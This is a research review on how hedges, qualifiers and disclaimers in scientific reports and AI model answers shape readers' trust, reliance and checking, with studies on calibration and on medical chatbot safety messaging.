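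Peters and colleagues considered two explanations for the experts' caution. The one that fits the ratings better is that experts take a generic as a broad claim and distrust it, in which case narrower wording should make a large difference. The other is that experts read every generic as if it already contained a hedge, because colleagues in their field know the usual limits. Adding an explicit hedge would then change little. Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople on these generics, so knowledge of the field seems to matter more than having a higher degree.

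Scientists still write generics, perhaps for brevity or because they expect readers to fill in the limits themselves. The ratings suggest that lay readers often don't.

The models gave higher ratings than laypeople on all three scales. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since DeepSeek often supported its ratings with related research that a human reader might not know. But a well-supported finding can still vary from one person to another, and published research tends to leave out studies that found no effect.

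The researchers asked human participants and AI models which wording would best report a significant finding with a medium effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and one of its answers included the explanation that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time.

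Participants' comments suggest that the two kinds of hedge affect readers differently. Many thought "the study suggests" struck a good balance, whereas one complained that a conclusion with "might" "doesn't need any study at all". But the ratings combine four conclusions with "suggests" and two with "might", so they can't show whether one hedge caused most of the fall in credibility. Participants also read single sentences out of context, and some may have rated how broad a sentence sounded instead of how widely they believed the finding applied.

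### "Predicts" in place of "causes"

Psychologists often avoid the word "causes" when they haven't run an experiment. They write that early reading skill "predicts" later test scores, which leaves open whether one produces the other. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) tested how this caution affects readers in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*.

They wrote summaries of two fictional studies, one about early scientific reasoning and the other about reading. Each summary had one version that referred to causes and another that used "predicts", and both versions ended with the same policy recommendation, such as extra resources for teaching reading. That recommendation makes sense only if better reading causes later success. The 142 participants, mostly psychology researchers and doctoral students, each read one summary of each kind.

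Participants rated the quality of the design and analysis higher when the summary of an otherwise identical study said "predicts". The difference was 0.34 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on which participants and answers the researchers included. Support for the policy recommendation was also 0.16 to 0.25 points higher with this more cautious wording, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of the four analyses.

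The higher quality ratings may be reasonable. A study that accounts for only a few other factors, such as family income, gives poor support for "causes" and better support for "predicts", so readers may have marked down the bolder version for claiming too much. The support for the recommendation is harder to justify, because changing the verb did not strengthen the case for spending money on reading lessons.

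Many participants didn't recognise the caution. When Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues asked how many of the two summaries used explicitly causal language, 53 people said both. The researchers suspect these readers saw "predict" as a causal word. Even the 55 participants who answered correctly and met the other criteria gave the cautious version higher quality ratings.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Peters and colleagues, in which people found hedged findings less credible. But one study measured how far people believed a sentence, and the other measured how good they thought the research was. A reader can admire a researcher's caution and still follow advice that doesn't reflect it. The qualifier applied to the result, but the recommendation at the end had none. The participants were also specialists, so the experiment can't show how laypeople would respond.

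### Whether hedging costs trust

A writer might leave out a hedge for fear of seeming unreliable. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a commentary on earlier research, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) conclude that communicators can often express uncertainty without losing trust. They distinguish single words such as "might" from disclaimers about the limits of a study.

Disclaimers have had mixed effects on trust. In one experiment, college students read news articles about cancer research and rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy when the scientist discussed the study's limitations. In a repeat with people in shopping malls, only the journalist's rating rose. In a German study of long COVID, people trusted a scientist less after he or she stressed the uncertainty of an estimate. But the scientist had gone as far as to call the result "of limited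 significance", and readers may reasonably wonder why anyone would report a figure and then dismiss it.

Several studies of single-word hedges found no effect on trust. Another found that casual hedges such as "sort of", unlike "may", gave a worse impression of the speaker, but only to people who scored lower on scientific reasoning.

Trust can also change when new evidence arrives. In an experiment about COVID-19 vaccines, participants read a government representative's statement about how well a vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than stated. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people whose statement had mentioned uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when a source expresses uncertainty repeatedly, as happens to anyone who uses a chatbot every day.

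These findings give a writer little reason to leave out an honest hedge, but they don't show that including it protects readers. If a hedge leaves trust unchanged or increases it, readers may be just as willing to follow the advice.

### Whether a qualifier lasts until the reader acts

Most of these studies measured people's reactions while they could see the qualifier or soon after. But people may act on a claim weeks later, or hear it from someone who read the original.

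Liu and Fox Tree (2012), in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, found that people remembered hedged information better but were less likely to repeat it. Losing a hedge this way is fairly safe, because the doubtful information is lost too. It would be more dangerous to repeat the claim without its limit. For example, "You can use this for cleaning, but not in food" might become "you can use this".

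People can similarly remember a claim but forget that it was false. In *How warnings about false claims become recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) told people that certain consumer claims were false. Repeating the warning helped older adults reject the claims at first. But three days later, those who had seen the warning more often were more likely to remember the claims as true. The researchers argue that repetition had made the claims familiar, while the memory of where they came from had faded.

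Later work casts doubt on the idea that repeating a warning does more harm than good. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the research and concluded that such backfire effects are not a robust finding. The claim that corrections wear off has better support. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (2017), Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky found that people over 65 were worse at continuing to believe that a myth was false. More detailed explanations produced longer-lasting changes in belief, which is a reason to explain why a claim is wrong as well as saying that it is wrong.

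People can also forget the word "not". In *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) found that people handle a negative better when they can replace it with a positive idea, as when "not guilty" becomes "innocent". "Not adventurous" has no such ready opposite, so people are more likely to forget the "not" and remember "adventurous". By this reasoning, someone might remember "poisonous" more reliably than "not for food", although the researchers tested descriptions of people, not safety warnings.

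An AI summary can leave out a qualifier from the original text, so the reader never sees it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals did, even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

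The researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If, for example, 10% of the human summaries contained one, about 35% of the models' summaries would.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study. The 2026 experiment by Peters and colleagues suggests a possible reason. ChatGPT-5 rated generics as far more credible than people did and often preferred them for reporting a result, so it may be inclined to drop qualifiers. But the experiment tested how models rated and chose single sentences, not whether ChatGPT-5 leaves out more qualifiers than earlier models when it summarises a whole article.

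## AI answers that say how sure they are

AI assistants also hedge their answers, for example by starting with "I'm not sure, but". In experiments, people have read such answers and then accepted them, rejected them or checked them elsewhere. These experiments are a better guide to what readers do than much of the evidence on labels and science reports, which covers only what people understood or believed.

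### "I'm not sure, but" in a medical answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. One of the three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers had a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Everyone could also search the internet.

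The engine was right on four questions and wrong on four. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Measure | AI, no hedges | AI, "I'm not sure, but" | AI, "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
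| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and confidence in it, and they raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but none was statistically significant. People with no AI did best, which is unsurprising because the engine was wrong half the time. About 93% of them reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges.

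The experiment gives only weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. In the "It's not clear" group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the "I'm not sure" group, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not significant. This may be partly because "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole engine, including its unhedged answers. People in that group were also less willing to use the engine than people in the other two AI groups.

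Some overreliance remained even when the engine hedged. On the four questions that the engine got wrong, people answered incorrectly about 35% of the time without AI and 67% of the time when they saw the engine's answer without a hedge. They still gave the wrong answer 48% of the time when it began with a first-person hedge, and 52% when it began with an impersonal one. These figures come from an exploratory analysis.

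Kim and colleagues asked participants why the engine had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people in the hedged groups, 102 thought it couldn't answer that particular question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. Readers who explain a hedge in either of those last two ways have little reason to check the answer, like the supplement buyers who thought FDA's notice was a legal formality.

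### Confident wording, long answers and calibration

The medical experiment tested hedges of only one strength, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three. Its 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some saw the model's ordinary explanations, while others saw explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

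People's confidence in an answer rose with the certainty it expressed, from "not sure" to "sure", for all three models the researchers used. It was also higher for long explanations than for short ones (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5), and lowest for answers that consisted only of the statement of confidence. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge at the start of a long, fluent answer may therefore lose some of its effect by the end.

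The researchers also measured how closely people's confidence matched how often the answers were right. If people are 90% confident in a set of answers but only 60% are right, the gap is 0.30. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A second measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares people's confidence with the model's own, which is the probability it assigned to its answer.

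| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People's, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
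| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's confidence, the gap between their performance and the model's own shrank by about half or more, except with PaLM 2, where it shrank by about a third.

The researchers showed each style of wording regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence, so nobody in the experiment used an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, which is a smaller improvement.

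In the multiple-choice experiments, matched wording made people's confidence better informed but did not make the answers they chose themselves more accurate. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A reader who doubts an answer needs some way to find a better one, and these participants had only their own knowledge, whereas those in the medical experiment could search the internet.

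### Relying on the same hedge in different languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people treat a hedge the same way in two languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's…", and the person chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

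People relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that it conveys less doubt. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to state its confidence in Japanese, it mostly used weak expressions. These hedges may protect Japanese users less than their frequency suggests, because participants partly discounted them.

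The researchers calculated the risk from a confidently worded answer by multiplying how often people relied on such wording by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used it. The risk was 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. These figures don't account for GPT-4o using confident wording less often in Japanese, and the reliance and error rates came from different sets of questions.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked people what range of confidence an AI answer conveyed, and collected seven to ten usable sets of responses in each of seven languages. Japanese readers gave lower figures for confident wording than readers of any of the other six languages. Together with the reliance experiment, this suggests that people can read less confidence into a phrase and still rely on it more. The comparison is tentative because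 the studies used different people and phrases, but it would fit the earlier distinction between what readers believe and what they do.

### Marking doubtful words and prompting people to check

An assistant can express doubt about a whole answer or about part of it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared the two with 192 university-educated Americans, who answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI answer. As in the earlier medical experiment, the AI was right on half of them. A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

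- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that gave each step of the reasoning its own score
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word.

The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The whole-answer score did not significantly change agreement or checking, though it did make people less confident in their final answers. The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on a source for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty display. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate.

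Shading a few words may have made the rest of the answer look safe. The diagram may have made people feel that the AI had already done the checking, and one participant who saw it said the tool had summarised "all key information". The rise in agreement was only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so the finding needs replicating. The displays used scores and colours, so a hedging word might not have the same effect.

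In a small pilot study, people checked sources more often when a chatbot hedged. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, asked six people in Seoul to accept or reject a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Each answer had a source that either supported it or was clearly unrelated. People opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it did not. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of answers when it supported the answer and 16% when it was unrelated.

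The hedge had much less effect on what people accepted, though with unrelated sources acceptance fell from 60% to 50%. The figures are hard to reconcile. If they are all right, then when people left the source unopened, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, and they should not have been able to tell the two apart without looking. Six participants are too few to show how much the hedge increased checking, but an increase is plausible because Kim and colleagues also found that people searched the internet more often after a first-person hedge (34% of the time, compared with 23%).

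Readers who want to check an answer still have to work out what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in long AI answers, and some found it hard to say which part they doubted. The researchers then built a tool that picks out doubtful passages, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do about it. In a comparison with 18 people, the tool made checking more efficient than simple confidence cues did.

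### When it is reasonable to ignore a hedge

A reader can reasonably ignore a hedge if the assistant hedges its right answers as often as its wrong ones, because the hedge doesn't help tell them apart.

Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and hedges 20% of its answers, right or wrong. A hedged answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a reader who was willing to act at 10% should still act. Now suppose it hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a hedged answer is wrong are

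(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.67

or a 40% chance. That is above the 33% threshold in the earlier example, so the same reader should now hold back.

The hedges in the medical experiment were of the uninformative kind, yet people who saw first-person hedges did better. They had been trusting an engine that was no better than a coin toss, and almost anything that sent them to another source would have helped. With a more reliable engine, hedges placed at random could do harm, because they also lead people to reject right answers. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the engine was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, the hedge helps on balance when

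8.4 × *w* > 3.0 × (1 − *w*)

which means when *w* is above about 26%. For the impersonal hedge, which cost 11.7 points on right answers and gained 15.2 on wrong ones, the break-even point is about 43%. These are rough figures from a small number of questions, and they leave out any effect of the hedges on people's trust in the other answers. But they show why a random hedge that helps users of a poor assistant might not help users of a good one.

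### Whether models' hedges track their accuracy

Many recent models do not use hedges consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still count as consistent if it always used the word in the same way. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these estimates for each hedge.

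The average confidence levels behind different hedges were close together. Their standard deviation within a set of questions was typically about 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and about 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The confidence behind a given hedge also changed with the subject. When the researchers used GPT-5's averages from one set of questions to predict its confidence in new sentences, the error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for sentences from the same set and 0.26 for sentences from a different set. A user who has learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's history answers therefore cannot safely assume that it means the same in a medical answer.

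Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly similar order across sets of questions, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. When the researchers left those sentences out, the average correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So readers may learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but they learn much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

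Confidence in this sense is only consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Terranova and colleagues compared hedged wording with actual accuracy in 23 versions of small and medium-sized open models. On questions without a list of options, some of these models' hedges had a calibration error of 0.49, though larger models tended to be better calibrated. On multiple-choice tests, hedges were better calibrated than the confidence percentages the models stated, and calibration was better in English than in most of the other languages.

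In medicine, the confidence percentages that AI models state are often uninformative. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, the correlation between ChatGPT-5's stated confidence and its accuracy was −0.09, not significantly different from zero. Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT-4o had similar results. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that older models such as GPT-4 stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 whether their answers were right or wrong. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were more informative, because they were significantly more likely to be above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones.

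*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that, on trivia questions, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet were all better than people at giving higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, although none was especially good at it. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used confident wording, while two Llama models were about equally accurate however confident their wording was.

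Developers can also improve how well hedges match a model's confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the hedges in a finished answer to fit a separate estimate of that confidence. The method consistently did better than prompt instructions, but it can't be more accurate than the estimate it starts from. There may be more room for improvement when the stakes are high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

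Even a model that hedged as accurately as its confidence allowed would hedge many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its right ones. If it hedged the doubtful answers instead, about 375 right answers and 230 wrong ones out of every 1,000 would have a hedge. A hedged answer would then have a 38% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for an unhedged one. That difference is useful, but a user who checked the hedged answers would find that most were right, and might conclude that the hedges were not worth reading.

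### Doubt about a fact that is true

All of these experiments vary how much doubt an answer expresses about whether it is true, but none varies whether the answer says what it shouldn't be used for. The statement that bromide can replace chloride is true in some chemical settings, so an assistant with perfectly calibrated hedges would have no reason to hedge it, even for someone about to eat bromide.

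A hedge might not help that person much. If "I'm not sure, but" prompted them to look up whether bromide can replace chloride, they would find chemistry sources that agreed with the answer. In the Seoul experiment, people who opened a source that agreed with the answer were much more likely to accept it than people who opened one that did not. The reader needs to ask whether bromide is safe to eat, and a hedge about the chemistry does not prompt that question.

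Participants in the medical experiment answered set questions, each with one correct answer for everybody, and their choices could not affect their own health. The fall from 67% to 48% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people would follow "but not in food", a use restriction that applies only to some readers. To test such a restriction, researchers could ask people to plan a low-salt diet with an assistant's help, vary how the answer limits the use of an unsuitable chemical, and record whether participants choose that chemical.

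## Disclaimers, cautious tone and user decisions in medical chatbot answers

Chatbot answers to health questions often include a disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", or a referral, which is advice to see one. Only the referral gives the reader a next step. Researchers don't always count the two separately, so their figures for how cautious chatbots are can differ widely.

### How often chatbots add a caution

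In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
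|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline was less steady than it looks. The only model from 2022 was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about the safety of medicines, at 2.5%. The researchers reached the models through programming interfaces, so they did not count permanent notices on chat websites.

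In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited 41 models on mental health questions. They wrote 19 cases, each in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and ended each prompt with one of five questions, such as what the model would recommend. They ran every prompt three times, which produced 35,055 answers. Another language model classified the answers, labeling 85% as advising the user to see a professional and 11% as including a disclaimer. These rates varied with whether the question appeared to come from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient.

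| Person asking | Answers with a referral | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 66% | 6% |
| Caregiver or patient | 95% | 14% |

The clinician wrote in clipped medical notes and the patient made spelling mistakes, so the models may have been responding partly to the style of the messages. The classifier may also have overcounted referrals. In a sample of 200 answers, it found a referral in 85%, while human coders found one in 74%.

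The 0.97% from 2025 and the 85% from 2026 don't show that developers restored the missing warnings, because they measure different things. The 85% is the share of answers with phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician", which Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded from the 0.97%. The comparable figure for 2026 is 11%, but even that doesn't show a recovery, since the two papers used different questions and detection methods. Both tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Sharma and colleagues found a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental health answers, while Flathers and colleagues found one in 12% of its answers to patients and 24% of those to caregivers.

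Disclaimer rates also varied widely between models. The average was 11%, but 21 of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on a single scale and recorded the strongest caution in each answer. They gave 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended seeing a professional. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the study by Sharma and colleagues, but here 89% of its answers told the patient to see a professional, in some cases urgently.

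A model can also be cautious by leaving something out. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked an open question about what to recommend, the models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When the patient asked specifically about medication, the rate rose to 79%. Leaving a drug out prevents misuse of the information, but a patient who doesn't know to ask may never hear of the treatment.

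### Tentative answers that still sound confident

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, three for each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The answers were either accurate or inaccurate, and worded either confidently or tentatively. Seven included a disclaimer.

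Participants rated on a seven-point scale how confident the chatbot sounded and whether they would follow its advice. The table shows the average ratings for each type of answer.

| Type of answer | Exchanges | Sounded confident | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
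| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

Tentative answers sounded about as confident to people as the others. The chatbot's recommendation made much more difference than its tone, and people were more than a point less willing to follow inaccurate advice than accurate advice. They still missed some errors. In the headache example, 36% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate.

Tone may have had a weak effect partly because the tentative answers weren't very tentative. The inaccurate headache answer was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", followed by a suggestion to rest and drink water. "Probably" expresses some doubt, but "just" makes the problem sound minor. Denecke and Gabarron did not check beforehand whether readers noticed a difference in tone. In written comments, some participants did object to words such as "probably" and "maybe", according to a language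 model's summary that nobody compared with human coding.

Participants also said whether they would seek a second opinion. Depending on the answer, between 50% and 89% said they would when it had a disclaimer, and between 41% and about 88% when it did not. The 41% may be a mistake, because the figures given for neutral and negative replies leave more than a fifth of participants unaccounted for. If the neutral and negative figures are right, at least 63% said they would seek a second opinion for every answer without a disclaimer, and the two ranges still overlap widely.

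This doesn't show that disclaimers have no effect, because the answers with and without them differed in other ways. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with four of the eight without. People may have wanted a second opinion on the inaccurate answers because the advice looked wrong. Among the answers with a disclaimer, the highest figure was for one that told a person to ignore worsening heartburn, which most participants recognised as bad advice.

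Participants also all saw the exchanges in the same order, so they may have become more suspicious or more tired as they went along. The disclaimers varied from "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" to "Please consult a healthcare provider", which is really a referral. Participants reported only what they would do about an imaginary illness. Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge these limits and describe their results as exploratory.

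### Experiments that vary only the warning

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing who sees a warning and keeping the rest of the answer the same. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) did this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* with 400 Americans, though not with medical questions. Participants answered two difficult logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After answering, they saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. For a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem, because the assistant might not know their full context.

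Like a hedge, a warning can put people off good advice as well as bad. The researchers therefore divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. For example, if people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, the ratio is 1.5. If a warning cuts these rates to 45% and 30%, the ratio is still 1.5, so people have become more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

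On the logic problems, the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio. Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the final answer, both more elaborate methods, did not. On the jar task, people who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the advice but were no better at choosing when to follow it. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

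A trial with 186 medical students found no benefit from the more familiar notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In the trial, described in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, the students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that the notice did not significantly change how likely students were to take the advice. But the researchers had made every case fit both diagnoses, so the students had no clear error to catch. The notice might have helped more with a plainly wrong answer.

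A much smaller experiment produced the most encouraging medical result. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people each ask simulated voice assistants four questions about medicines. Every reply could have caused harm if the person had acted on it. In one exchange, someone on a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant suggested aspirin and similar painkillers. Half the replies ended with a one-sentence disclaimer that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

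After hearing this disclaimer, people said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases, compared with 4 of 64 without it. That is a large difference, but in the other 45 cases with the disclaimer, people still didn't say they would contact one. Across all the replies, people said they would follow the harmful advice 42% of the time, and the researchers do not report that the disclaimer reduced this.

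The assistant also repeated each question before answering, sometimes correctly and sometimes garbled. People chose to follow the advice 33 times after a correct repetition and 21 times after a garbled one. A correct repetition showed that the assistant had heard the question, but some people seem to have taken it as a sign that the answer was right.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods tested. More specific information looks more promising. In one study, telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task.

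### What people take away from a correct answer

Even an accurate answer helps only if the user picks out the right part of it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about one or two of ten imaginary medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. For each one, they named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or a trusted health website.

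The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full description, but much of that knowledge was missing from the participants' final answers.

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
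| The user, in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because users left out information the model needed, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second drop occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

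People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time on average, while users of each model were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

The trial casts some doubt on how much referrals achieve, although it did not test disclaimers. Both the chatbot users and the control group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, with no significant difference between them. GPT-4o, one of the models in the trial, recommended seeing a professional in 88% of its answers to the patients' questions that Reis and colleagues collected. If it recommended one as often in the trial, its advice did little to make people take the problem more seriously. The questions in the trial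 were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Newer models would probably do better on the medical questions, but the researchers think it is unclear whether the people using them would also do better. A model that asks for missing symptoms could prevent some of the first loss. To prevent the second, it would have to make clear which of its suggestions matters most.

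### Repeated warnings

People tend to stop responding to what they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who sees the same disclaimer under hundreds of harmless answers may no longer notice it when an answer is dangerous. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that users can become desensitised in this way, citing OpenAI. Bo and colleagues also doubt that the benefit of their disclaimer would last, and suggest it may work best for new or occasional users.

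There is little direct evidence on whether people become habituated to AI disclaimers, because each of these experiments took place in a single session. Some of the voice assistant users predicted that they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time. Their prediction is plausible, because Bickmore and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with a product paid less attention to its warnings.

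Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, cites habituation as one reason a banner at the top of AI-related text had little influence. But the survey had only 52 respondents, mostly men and mostly highly educated, and did not follow them over time. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. This measure is doubtful, since people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential position.

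Readers learn little from a warning that never changes, even if they notice it every time. The same is true of hedges placed at random. In the mental health audit, GPT-5.6 Sol referred patients and caregivers to a professional in effectively all of its answers.

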